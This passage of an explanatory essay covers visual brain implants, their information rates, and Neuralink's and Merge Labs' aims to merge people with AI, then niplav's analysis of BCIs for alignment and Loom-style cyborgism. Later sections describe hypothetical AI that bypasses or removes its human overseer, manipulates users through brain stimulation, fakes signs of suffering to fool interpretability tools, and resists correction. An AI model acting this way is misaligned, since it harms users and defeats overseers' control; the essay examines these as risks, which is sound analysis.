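Phosphenes are also hard to combine into shapes. When researchers stimulated several surface electrodes at once, the spots typically merged, and people couldn't recognize the intended shape. Beauchamp and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision*, got better results by activating the electrodes one after another, so that a moving light traced each letter. According to Massive Science, participants named nearly 90% of the shapes correctly at 85 a minute, although they couldn't tell similar ones such as "C" and "O" apart. Tracing shows only one phosphene at a time, so a moving object may have changed position before the outline is complete.

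Simultaneous stimulation may fail because the brain does not group the phosphenes into a shape. Electrical interference between electrodes may not be the main cause, since Fine and Boynton's simulation leaves it out and the simulated letters were still unreadable when all the phosphenes appeared together.

### Five letters from 96 electrodes

*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. Surgeons placed 96 penetrating electrodes in her visual cortex and removed them six months later, without complications. A single electrode needed 67 microamperes on average to produce a phosphene. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that 88 of the 96 electrodes produced phosphenes and that she could locate objects with 100%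 accuracy.

Stimulating several electrodes together lowered the current each one needed and produced patterns she could tell apart. With training she recognized only five of the 26 letters (I, L, C, V and O), according to *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses*. A choice among five equally likely letters conveys 2.3 bits.

It is unclear how closely electrodes can be packed and still be useful. This participant saw separate phosphenes from electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart. Fine and Boynton cite informal observations from patients with another implant, for whom nearby electrodes produced irregular shapes about half a degree across that were hard to tell apart. The difference might depend on which part of the visual field the electrodes covered. Near the centre of gaze, a small step across the cortex corresponds to an almost imperceptible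 step in the visual field, so the simulation supports spacing electrodes more widely there. Of the three layouts that Fine and Boynton compared, the one with the fewest electrodes gave the clearest picture, although they judged this by eye.

Newer implants have more electrodes. In May 2026, surgeons in Chicago implanted 544 electrodes in the third participant in the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP) study (Illinois Tech, *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant*, 2026). The university says the device has improved participants' ability to navigate and do simple visual tasks, but its announcement includes no scores. Koff (2026), in *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*, reports that Orion, an implant with surface electrodes, showed lasting safety and measurable benefit over six years, according to a conference talk. Monkeys with 1,024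 electrodes have recognized simple shapes and letters, which is roughly what the woman with 96 electrodes could do. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, likewise finds that the evidence mainly supports recognizing simple shapes and letters and locating objects.

### Better results from the retina

An implant in the eye can leave much of the coding to the person's own nervous system. PRIMA, made by Science Corporation, is for people with advanced age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina. Surgeons slide a chip 2 millimetres wide, with 378 light-powered pixels, under the damaged area. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector beams it onto the chip as near-infrared light. Each pixel converts the light into pulses that stimulate the next layer of retinal cells. The remaining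 retinal circuits process the signal and send it down the optic nerve. Because an implant in the eye can't help someone whose optic nerve no longer works, researchers continue to develop cortical implants.

*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the device in 38 people, 32 of whom were available for testing a year later. Of these, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before the operation. The average gain was about 25 letters, and 27 people read letters, numbers or words at home. Questionnaire answers showed no change in daily life, though the trial was too small to rule one out. Nineteen of the 38 participants had a total of 26 serious adverse events, including a detached retina. Most occurred within two months of surgery and soon resolved.

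Without zoom, the participants' average acuity was 20/417, meaning they had to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 417 feet. This is almost exactly the limit set by the size of the pixels. But this is about as sharp as the side vision they already had, so the gains on the eye chart depended on the camera's image enhancement and its zoom, which magnified up to 12 times.

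Other magnifying aids typically add about 12 letters, so PRIMA may well do better, but the trial had no comparison group using an ordinary electronic magnifier. Science Corporation also designed the trial and analysed the data. The safest conclusion is that the chip restores some central vision and that people can use it to read enlarged text.

### How much of the signal a person perceives

PRIMA's specifications give a ceiling on how much it could write:

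pixels × log₂(brightness levels) × frames per second.

If each of the 378 pixels could only be on or off, 30 frames a second would carry 378 × 1 × 30 = 11,340 bits per second. With an assumed ten brightness levels, the maximum would be 378 × 3.32 × 30, or about 37,700 bits per second. *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* provides some evidence that people can distinguish more than two levels, since a man with an earlier retinal implant could distinguish shades of grey that differed in contrast by only 15%.

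The user perceives far less than this. The projector runs at 30 frames a second so that successive frames fuse into a steady image, so nobody could see 30 different pictures in that time. Neighbouring parts of a scene also tend to look alike, so many pixels repeat what others already show. One frame of on-off pixels could hold 378 bits, but recognizing one letter out of 26 conveys at most 4.7 bits.

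Reading tests give a better idea of how much information reaches the patient. An early cortical implant by Giles Brindley's group let a blind patient read at most 8.5 characters a minute. Review of Optometry describes a faster test with the Argus II retinal implant, in which researchers used six of its 60 electrodes to display braille. They showed each letter for half a second, and the patient read short words with up to 80% accuracy.

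| Channel | Characters or shapes per minute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early cortical implant | 8.5 at best | *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses* |
| Letters traced on the cortex | 85 | Massive Science |
| Braille through a retinal implant | Up to 120 | Review of Optometry |
| Text on a screen, healthy eyes | 1,700–2,700 | Zheng and Meister |

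The last row converts Zheng and Meister's reading estimate, which is somewhat high because it leaves out eye movements. Even so, healthy readers are probably about ten times as fast as the best implant result. A channel that writes into a sighted person's brain would have to be faster than normal reading. Extra pixels alone wouldn't be enough, since a healthy eye already supplies far more data than a reader can use.

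Blind people can already get text through speech or braille, so a visual implant would be more useful for showing them where the door is or whether someone has come into the room.

### Blindsight, announced and published

Neuralink's visual implant, Blindsight, would send images from a camera in a pair of glasses to electrodes in the visual cortex. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that in March 2025 Musk promised a first human implantation by the end of that year. According to Insight, he later said it could happen in early 2026, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. In December 2026 he wrote that it was coming "soon". Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) notes that Neuralink had not reported any human implantation by November.

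The company has presented results only from monkeys. At a conference in June 2025, it showed that stimulating a monkey's visual cortex led to eye movements consistent with seeing a phosphene. This is evidence that the monkey noticed a spot of light and roughly where it was, but it doesn't show that the monkey saw a picture. The FDA gave Blindsight "breakthrough device" status in 2024, which speeds up its review but doesn't permit a human trial or sales.

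Musk expects the first users to see something like Atari graphics and later users to see in very high resolution, perhaps even in infrared or radar. Fine and Boynton's simulations suggest that the organization of the visual cortex will limit resolution for the foreseeable future, whatever the hardware. Infrared cameras can already show their pictures on an ordinary screen, so infrared vision through an implant would be a smaller advance than it sounds.

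The most doubtful promise is sight for people born blind. The participants who read traced letters had lost their sight as adults and knew what letters looked like. The ICVP study accepts only people who had normal or near-normal vision for at least their first ten years. Philip Troyk, who leads the ICVP, says in *Neuralink's Blindsight Device Is Likely to Disappoint* (Uyeno, 2024) that Neuralink's messaging may detract from technology that does have potential. He has a competing device, but his objection is reasonable because people deciding whether to have brain surgery need to know what they are likely to see.

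### Light and transplanted neurons

One way to avoid the limits of electrodes is to make neurons respond to light, usually by giving them a gene for a light-sensitive protein. A light source can then activate those cells without passing current through the surrounding tissue. In one human trial, researchers reported that using this technique in the eye restored limited vision, but light-driven interfaces in the brain remain unproven in people.

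Neuralink received a US patent on 17 November 2026 for a design that combines light with transplanted neurons. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex. Over several weeks, these cells would grow fibres into the brain and form connections with its neurons. A camera above the graft would read the transplanted neurons' activity, and a light source would switch them on to send signals into the brain.

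The patent's experiments were all in mice. Reading worked fairly well. Eleven mice learned to control a tone with the activity of their grafted neurons, and as a group they beat chance by the third day. Writing worked in only three of seven mice, after an average of 21 days' training. According to the patent, it failed in the others because too few cells took up the light-sensitive gene.

Science Corporation, which two of the patent's inventors founded, has a similar design. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, five of nine mice learned to report when light activated their transplanted neurons. Detecting whether a light is on requires only one bit of information, far less than an image. The company hopes to test a device in a person by early 2028.

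Transplanted cells could reduce the damage from pushing wires into the brain, but researchers would still have to work out which pattern of light produces which experience. That may depend on where the new fibres grow. A graft that has joined the brain's circuits would also presumably be harder to remove than an electrode.

### The dangers of write access

Too much stimulation can cause a seizure. Fernández and colleagues warn that the milliampere currents of surface electrodes could make the cortex progressively more excitable, especially when many electrodes are active at once. *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness* mentions seizures, infections and system failures with the surface implants that William Dobelle developed. Penetrating electrodes use far less current each, but showing that one is safe doesn't show that hundreds are safe together, because their currents add.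 If 500 electrodes each needed 67 microamperes at once, the total would be about 33 milliamperes. That wouldn't necessarily cause a seizure, because the current would be spread over a larger area and each electrode needs less current when they are stimulated together.

Stimulation can also change perception unexpectedly. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo et al., 2026) describes an improvement in natural vision after stimulation of the visual cortex, which shows that an implant's effects may go beyond the phosphenes it is supposed to produce. Mood changes are more of a concern with implants that target other circuits. For example, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease has triggered mania in some patients.

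The software that chooses what to display can also mislead the user. It has only a few hundred pixels, so it must leave out nearly everything, for example by showing only the edges of objects. If it leaves out the edge of a kerb, the user has no fuller picture to compare with. Fine and Boynton describe using deep learning to find the best stimulation pattern for an implant, which might give clearer images but would make such omissions harder to predict. Showing a copy of the processed image on a screen would at least let a sighted helper see what the software had left out.

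People can usually recognize a phosphene as artificial, but a signal could influence their decisions without their noticing it as separate from what they see. *Playing the electric light orchestra* reviews experiments in which stimulation biased what monkeys reported seeing. In the best-known type, a monkey watches moving dots and indicates their direction while researchers stimulate neurons that prefer one direction. The monkey then chooses that direction more often. A person might believe that the dots had moved that way.

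Someone who reads a suspicious sentence on a screen can reread it, ask where it came from or show it to a friend before acting on it. They can't do any of this with a bias in their own perception, so any check would have to come from outside, such as a record of every stimulation pattern that the user's doctor could examine. The user also needs a reliable way to stop the signal. PRIMA users can simply take off the glasses, because the chip runs on light from them.

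## Merging with AI: Neuralink's stated aim and Merge Labs

Neuralink's trials are medical, but Elon Musk has a larger aim for the company. He believes humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued for a merge in 2017 and helped launch Merge Labs in January 2026. Both men mean a coupling of brains and AI systems so close that the two act as one.

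### Musk's case for bandwidth

Musk explained his reasoning in an August 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). A speaker has to compress an idea into a few syllables and hope that the listener can reconstruct it. Musk estimated that people communicate less than one bit per second on average, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens in a day. He said that for an AI that communicates at terabits per second, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree", and even a benign AI would get bored waiting. Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore to increase the bandwidth between people and AI. Musk thought the company might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years.

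Musk's figure for people counts each token as one bit, although a token can carry up to 17 bits. The figure is still about right, because at 1 bit per character it holds for anyone who speaks and types fewer than about 17,000 words a day. But it is an average that includes time spent asleep or silent. People convey about 13 bits per second while talking, and a faster link wouldn't help when they have nothing to say.

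Musk compares a person's average message rate with the capacity of a machine's cables, which enormously exaggerates the gap between people and AI. A chatbot that wrote 100 tokens a second would send at most 1,700 bits per second, at up to 17 bits per token. AI systems can communicate faster than that by running many copies or by passing activations to each other directly, so the gap is real and may grow. To reach a megabit per second by 2029, Neuralink would have to raise its record of 11.32 bits per second nearly 90,000-fold, even though deliberate human behaviour seems to convey only about 10 bits per second.

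Musk himself raised the objection that having to compress an idea forces people to work out what is essential in it. He expects faster communication to be far more verbose, just as programs became bloated once computers had more memory, so some of the extra bits would be padding.

He also said that people would contribute "a source of will" to a partnership with a much more intelligent AI. In his account, the cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter than the limbic system, which supplies basic drives, yet it spends most of its effort satisfying those drives. Phones and computers form a third layer that serves the other two, and an AI might do the same. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without the other. An AI system doesn't depend on its user in this way, so the analogy describes the outcome Musk wants but gives little reason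 to expect it.

Musk later testified in court that AI safety is Neuralink's long-term goal, according to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*. He argued that a close symbiosis between humans and AI makes AI more likely to serve humanity's interests.

### Altman's "best-case scenario"

Altman argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that the process had already begun. Phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. If two species both want to dominate the planet, he reasoned, they will come into conflict, so the best outcome is for everyone to be on "one team". Otherwise people may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". (A bootloader is a small program that starts up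 a larger one and then has nothing left to do.)

Altman's merge doesn't have to involve an implant. He wrote that people could plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot", so bandwidth isn't essential to it. His examples of the merge so far also weaken his case for it. In each, software that optimizes for its creators' goals shapes what a person does or feels, and Altman admits that he became extremely addicted to the internet. People are already closely coupled to their social media feeds, but that hasn't aligned the feeds with their users' interests.

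Altman has since described a more modest aim. In August 2025, according to R&D World, he said that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond to it, and "Maybe I want read-only". Such a device would let people give ChatGPT input without typing, which falls short of a merge. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with his newer promise to build tools that "augment and elevate people" instead of entities that replace them.

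### Merge Labs

Merge Labs launched publicly on 15 January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) names six co-founders. Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman are researchers who have worked on new kinds of BCI, and Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Altman are technology entrepreneurs. Some press reports mention only Altman. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) says the company is reportedly a spin-off of Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that Aflalo and Norman founded to develop ultrasound BCIs.

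Merge Labs raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its share (The Decoder, *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*). *OpenAI rockets $250 million into Altman’s Merge Labs brain-AI bridge* (Çelebi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said OpenAI was the largest investor. OpenAI stresses that Altman co-founded Merge Labs "in a personal capacity". But Altman runs OpenAI and sits on Merge Labs' board, so OpenAI's investment isn't an independent endorsement of the science.

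OpenAI will also help Merge Labs build AI models for scientific research. OpenAI expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can interpret a user's intent from "limited and noisy signals", as speech decoders already do.

### Ultrasound and engineered proteins

The founders described their approach in an interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Implanted electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain, while ultrasound can travel many centimetres through tissue. Norman says it can image huge areas of the brain, if not all of it, with a resolution of 100 micrometres.

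Ultrasound imaging normally detects neural activity through blood. Aleph, a company building an ultrasound scanner for the head, explains in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that the body delivers more blood to neurons when they fire. Sound waves scatter off red blood cells, which lets a scanner map blood flow and volume. Aleph argues that thoughts are spread all over the brain, whereas 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it.

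Wide coverage reduces detail and speed. A cube of mouse cortex 100 micrometres across contains about 90 neurons, so each point in an image of that resolution blends the activity of many cells. Imaging based on blood flow, such as fMRI, is also slow. To get a clearer signal, Merge Labs wants to put "molecular reporters" into neurons. These are proteins that would change the ultrasound signal according to what the cell is doing.

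Ultrasound could also write to the brain. In sonogenetics, researchers give cells a gene that makes them respond to ultrasound, then control them with a focused beam. Rice (2025) writes in *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* that a commercial product would need precise genetic targeting, safe and lasting delivery, and equipment that works reliably outside the laboratory where it was invented.

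Delivery is a major obstacle for reading as well. Merge Labs hasn't explained how it would get its proteins into neurons, but Core Memory presumes that it would use gene therapy. No current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and a large enough dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain, in which case surgeons would still have to open the skull. The company promises to avoid implants in brain tissue, which would spare patients the damage that electrodes cause. But nobody has an easy way to remove a gene from neurons all over the brain, whereas surgeons can remove an electrode.

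BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in an unofficial database, lists Merge Labs' device as pre-clinical, with no published human data. The device therefore has no published information rate to compare with Harrell's or Arbaugh's. Forest Neurotech, however, has imaged patients' brains with ultrasound chips and presented results from deeper in the brain than electrodes reach.

Other companies are working on the problem that the skull distorts ultrasound. The best earlier results came from people and animals with part of the skull removed. In June 2026, Aleph published a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull by tracking microbubbles in the blood. The company calls it the most detailed image of its kind and released the data and software so that others can check it. The image shows anatomy rather than brain activity, so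 it is an early step towards reading the brain. Another company, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound without surgery, according to *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026).

### Would enhanced people make AI safer?

Supporters make three different claims about how a brain interface could reduce the risk from AI. The first is that it would make people more intelligent. The second is that it would merge people with AI systems, so that they come to share interests or make decisions jointly. The third is that recordings of brain activity might help to train AI models on human values, and so help with alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match what people want.

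The case for enhancement is that smarter researchers might solve alignment sooner, or get better at working out what happens inside AI models. Writing and computers made human thinking faster and better. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a post on LessWrong (a forum where people discuss AI risk), niplav suggests that BCIs might do so on a similar or larger scale.

A more ambitious idea is to connect the brain to an artificial neural network that learns to predict the brain's activity and sends its predictions back. The brain might learn to use the network as extra tissue. But training could take years. Suppose the network needed as much data as GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that learned from about 570 gigabytes of text. An implant that took ten on-or-off readings a second from each of 3,000 neurons would collect 30,000 bits per second, so it would need almost five years of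 continuous recording to collect that much data. Training could take even longer if such readings are harder to learn from than text.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that brain implants would greatly improve human abilities. He argued that the senses already deliver more information than people can absorb, so extra data would help little unless the brain also got better at interpreting it. Zheng and Meister's comparison of the senses with behaviour supports his argument. An implant might in principle improve memory or attention instead of adding data, but no existing device has made a healthy person smarter.

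niplav points out that Bostrom's chapter is about whether BCIs could produce superintelligence, not whether they would make AI safe. A different objection applies even if enhancement works. The people who build more powerful AI could use the same implants as the people who try to make it safe, so both kinds of work would speed up. niplav sees two ways out. The implants might make people wiser as well as more intelligent, or a safety-minded company might get far ahead and supply them only to alignment researchers. The second would concentrate extraordinary intelligence in a few people, and niplav worries that they could become "drunk with power".

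A fair test would give unfamiliar research problems to two groups, one using an AI model through a BCI and the other using the same model through a screen. If the BCI group did clearly better, that would be evidence that the BCI enhances people's abilities. If both groups improved equally, the improvement would come from the AI model.

### Faster interaction or shared goals

niplav couldn't find a clear explanation of what merging with an AI system would involve, and considers this worrying for an idea on which someone has built a whole company. The post therefore works through several possibilities:

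- The AI proposes outcomes, the person signals how desirable each one is, and the AI pursues those with the highest ratings.
- The person follows the AI's reasoning as it happens and objects to anything suspicious.
- The person takes over the part of the work where a misaligned AI would be most dangerous, such as long-term planning.
- The person can override the AI's decisions at any time.

A person could do all of these with a keyboard and screen, so niplav concludes that merging is "just faster interaction". Cyborgism is a proposal for a similar partnership through text alone, in which people continuously steer language models as tools of thought.

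A BCI would speed up human supervision of AI only by a fixed factor. If it makes people twice as fast at supervising an AI system, their advantage disappears once the system becomes twice as capable. In general, a k-fold speed-up offsets log₂ k doublings. If the amount of AI work that needed checking doubled every year, a BCI that made supervisors ten times as fast would let them keep up for about 3.3 years (log₂ 10), and a thousandfold speed-up would let them keep up for about ten.

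A supporter could answer that 3.3 years might be enough time to solve alignment. niplav also concedes that quantity can have "a quality of its own". Someone who can check every action an agent takes can supervise it much better than someone who checks one in ten. But checking more actions helps only if the supervisor can recognize a harmful one. If an AI's goals are bad and its plans are too complicated for people to judge, showing them the plans faster won't help.

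Human work also takes up a growing share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose a task takes an AI 60 minutes and a person 6 minutes, 1 for typing and 5 for reading and deciding. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, the total falls from 66 minutes to 6.6. An instantaneous link from the person's brain would then save the minute of typing, leaving 5.6 minutes, while removing the person would leave 0.6. niplav expects teams that include people to lose out to AI systems working alone, both for this reason and because AI systems may come to think in concepts that take time to translate into human ones.

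But laws, as well as competition, affect how people use technology. A law could require human approval for dangerous actions, even if that slowed the work. The law would keep people in control, and a faster link would make it easier to obey. This is a modest and realistic argument for BCIs.

niplav's most serious objection concerns motives. If an AI system has different goals from the person connected to it, the person's power to interfere is an obstacle, so the system has a reason to remove or bypass that person. A merge would therefore be safe only with an AI that was already aligned. niplav assumes that AI systems are maximizers, which pursue an objective as far as they can, and it is debatable how well this describes today's language models. The objection still exposes the weak point in Altman's essay. Two parties with conflicting goals don't become one team when the connection between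 them gets faster.

### A route into the person

A link that writes to the brain could give an unsafe AI direct influence over its user. People have a lot of practice resisting manipulation through speech, because other people have always tried to manipulate them, but they have none resisting interference with their neurons. Engineers could restrict the link to a few signals in one small area, but niplav thinks this would make it less useful and might not be enough, because brain areas aren't isolated from one another. The experiments in which electrical stimulation biased what monkeys reported seeing suggest that the risk is more than theoretical.

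Building devices that only read from the brain, as Altman suggested, would prevent an AI from influencing it directly through the device. But the AI could still use the recordings to learn how its user reacts and choose its words accordingly. niplav adds that a model might also manipulate someone who is inspecting it. If it knew which tools the inspector used, it could change its internal workings so that the tools showed signs of suffering, in order to win more freedom.

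A read-only device also couldn't deliver everything Musk wants, because some of it requires writing signals into the brain. He imagines people communicating with each other up to 1,000 times faster than normal, and notes that the recipient would need a Neuralink too, to absorb the signals fast enough.

Researchers could test the merge claim by secretly giving an AI agent a harmful goal and asking people to supervise it, some through a BCI and others with a keyboard. If the BCI users caught more of the harmful actions, and kept their lead as the agents became more capable, that would be evidence against niplav's constant-factor argument. If their lead shrank with each new agent, that would support the argument. A separate experiment should check whether users of devices that stimulate the brain notice when stimulation has changed a decision.

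### Thirty minutes of brain data

The proposal to train AI on brain recordings is less ambitious than a merge and easier to test. It appeared in a LessWrong post that niplav recommends, and most of the ideas came from conversations with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. AI models learn about people mainly from what people write, which reveals only a little of what they think. Brain recordings might supply more and better data. A model trained on them might come to process a sentence as a person does, instead of producing the same words through a process unlike human thought. The method only requires reading brain activity, so existing sensors outside the skull might be enough.

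There are three main versions of the proposal to use brain data in training AI. In the first, a model that learns to imitate people also imitates part of their brain activity, or receives that activity as an extra input while learning to imitate their sentences. In the second, brain recordings add detail to human feedback. For example, in a safety technique called debate, AI systems argue opposing positions before a human judge, whose brain activity might reveal doubts that their vote doesn't show. The third, value learning, uses brain data to narrow down which set of values best explains a person's behaviour.

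Hubinger asked how much meaningful data, excluding noise, a person wearing a BCI produces in 30 minutes compared with someone at a keyboard. Harrell's implant would supply about 46 million numbers in that time, but most of them would have nothing to do with his values. A rough estimate is possible for the feedback version. Suppose a person judges one AI answer every ten seconds, or 180 in half an hour:

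| What the person supplies in 30 minutes | Bits at most |
|---|---|
| Typed text at an expert's speed | 18,000 |
| 180 yes-or-no votes | 180 |
| 180 ratings on a ten-point scale | 600 |
| 180 yes-or-no reactions, decoded with 80% accuracy | 50 |
| 15 kinds of reaction to each answer, ten levels each, decoded perfectly | 9,000 |

The last row shows why the idea is attractive: a decoder might read approval, disgust, amusement and a dozen other reactions at once every ten seconds, and nobody could rate an answer on that many scales so often. But the 9,000 bits assume that the reactions are independent and that the decoder never makes a mistake. If the decoder read only approval and was right 80% of the time, the researchers would learn more by giving the person a button. Even 9,000 bits is half of what a fast typist could supply, though the typist would have to stop judging to type.

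To teach a decoder what the signals mean, researchers would also have to match brain activity to something they can observe, such as the person's own report of being amused or disgusted. If people can't describe a reaction reliably, the decoder has no reliable examples to learn from. A reaction can also differ from what the person values. Someone may feel a flash of pleasure at an insult and still think, a moment later, that the AI shouldn't have written it. A model that learned to produce the desired brain activity could end up much like the social media feeds that Altman found hard to resist.

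niplav doubts that the brain stores a person's ultimate values separately from their habits and plans, in a form that an AI system could use. More data could even make an AI less willing to accept correction. Some designs defer to people because they are uncertain what people want, so a system that could predict its supervisor almost perfectly would have little reason to wait for instructions.

The proposal might still have a small benefit despite these doubts, and a cheap experiment could test this. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same human ratings, adding EEG recordings to the training data for one of them. Both models would then predict what people conclude after careful thought, on questions neither had seen. If the recordings improved the predictions more than a finer rating scale or a few extra minutes of ratings did, the proposal would deserve serious investment.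 The experiment should also test heart rate, pupil size and facial expressions, because they are much easier to record than brain activity.

### Decades rather than years

Merge Labs said in its launch post, quoted by Observer, that it thinks about its work "in decades rather than years". Blania expects the work to take many years. Yet he became interested in brain interfaces because he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, might arrive very soon. If he is right about both, the interface will come too late to help people through AGI's arrival.

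OpenAI expects AI to speed up the research, which could shorten the wait. AI is less likely to shorten clinical trials by much, because doctors must follow patients for ten years to learn whether an implant or an altered gene is safe after ten years. People would also have to manage an AI good enough to design the interface without yet having the interface to help them. Strong results from molecular reporters in human patients within the next few years would make Merge Labs' plan look much more timely.

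This problem affects the data proposal least, since researchers could start with the sensors they already have. But the proposal competes for money and talent with other ways of making AI safer. After collecting the arguments, niplav considered BCI research about 1.5 times as valuable for alignment as before, but still expected more from interpretability.

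## Steering a language model through branching text: Loom and cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) proposed coupling people closely to AI models through text, without an implant. Kees and janus wanted alignment researchers to steer language models continuously while thinking, instead of handing tasks to autonomous AI agents and checking the results. They were arguing mainly against a plan by OpenAI to have automated assistants do much of the research on alignment while people oversaw them. They expected that, unless humanity coordinated to prevent it, someone would eventually build an agent that people couldn't control. They wanted to get as much useful work as possible out of language models before then, without making it happen sooner.

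### Simulators and agents

The proposal relies on base models, which are trained only to predict the next token of existing text, not to follow instructions. Kees and janus call such a model a simulator because sampling from it repeatedly plays out whatever the text has set up, whereas an agent chooses actions to reach a goal. For example, the model usually continues a physics lecture as a lecture and a quarrel between two characters as a quarrel.

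Base models make poor research assistants. Their writing loses coherence over long documents, and one mistake makes further mistakes more likely because the model continues from everything it has already written. Developers treat these as faults to fix, but Kees and janus object that each fix gives the model another ability it needs to act as an autonomous agent. They make the same objection to "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, because a good oracle needs most of the same abilities.

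Fixing a base model's weaknesses also removes traits that a person could use. A base model will take up any premise and can start afresh without the assumptions that keep a human stuck. Its outputs vary enormously, which is bad for a company that must avoid embarrassing answers but good for someone who wants the best of 50 attempts. Training on human ratings reduces this variation. Kees and janus would therefore leave the model as it is and have the person supply the goals, long-term memory and judgement. They use "cyborg" to mean a person and a model working together, guided only by the person's preferences.

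The distinction between simulators and agents is less clear than this suggests. One reader who liked the proposal pointed out in the comments that simulated characters sometimes seem to pursue goals.

### Growing a tree of text

The main example of a cyborg tool is Loom, which janus built for OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2020 janus was spending hours a day on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The game showed one continuation at a time, and each retry took about 15 seconds. The first continuation was usually far worse than the best of several, and often more than one was worth pursuing, but the game couldn't store branches. Loom can. A session goes like this:

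1. The user writes an opening, and the model generates several continuations of it.
2. The user reads them and picks one, or asks for more.
3. The user can edit the chosen text, even by a single word, and the model will continue from the edited version.
4. The model generates new continuations from the end of that text, or from any earlier point the user goes back to.
5. Loom keeps all the branches in a tree, which the user can search, bookmark and rearrange.

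janus usually branches again within a paragraph, and generates fewer than five continuations on average but sometimes more than 100. The largest of these trees runs to about 10,000 pages, with a longest single path of about 300.

Branching at regular intervals is wasteful because often only one next word makes sense. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a method that branches only where the model is uncertain. It adds possible next tokens, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a token with a probability of 99% gets no alternatives. If the most likely tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15% and 10%, the tree splits four ways.

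Choosing branches can control a text's topic and style without making the text true. For example, a base model wrote the essay *Language Ex Machina* from a single heading, while a person chose among branches on Loom and occasionally made small edits. The essay keeps to its subject, but most of its links lead to addresses that don't exist.

### Three bits at a time

Picking one of eight equally likely continuations conveys 3 bits. At one choice every 20 seconds, that is 0.15 bits per second, less than a sixtieth of an expert typist's rate. But each choice selects a whole passage. A 20-word continuation has about 100 characters, which is about 100 bits at one bit per character. The user supplies at most 3 of those bits, and random sampling supplies the rest. Ten choices supply 30 bits, enough to single out one path among a billion, although the user has read only 80 short passages.

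The user's reading speed limits how quickly they can choose between continuations. At the rate Zheng and Meister estimate for healthy readers, eight continuations of 20 words take about 18 to 28 seconds to read. Someone who skims eight paragraphs of 100 words instead can select five times as much text with the same 3-bit choice, but checks it less carefully.

Each added branch helps less than the one before. Going from eight branches to 16 doubles the reading and adds one bit. If all the time goes to reading, a choice among N branches yields log₂ N / N bits per passage read, which is highest at three branches (0.53) and falls to 0.38 at eight. That fits janus's habit of generating fewer than five. A larger batch makes sense when good continuations are rare. If one in 50 is good, a batch of eight has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 100 has an 87% chance.

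The 3 bits are an upper limit. If anyone could have guessed with 80% confidence which of the eight the user would pick, the choice conveys only about 1.3 bits. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, makes the same point about AI-generated pictures. Gwern estimates that one carefully made illustration contained fewer than 65 bits of human input, including fewer than 20 from repeatedly picking the best of four samples. Some of those selection bits only ruled out obvious failures such as mangled hands. The picture had perhaps six times as much human input as a typical blog illustration, but took closer to 100 times the effort.

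Loom therefore lets a person do more with each bit they send to the model, but doesn't let them send bits any faster. The AI copilot helped the paralysed man move blocks in much the same way. Typing is better for someone who already knows exactly what they want to say.

### What a single answer hides

Loom helps more with communication from the model to the user. Suppose a model recommends one treatment in 70% of its answers and another in 30%. A user who asks once sees one recommendation and can't tell how consistently the model gives it. Eight samples have a 94% chance of showing both. They are much less useful for finding rare behaviour, because something the model does 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of appearing.

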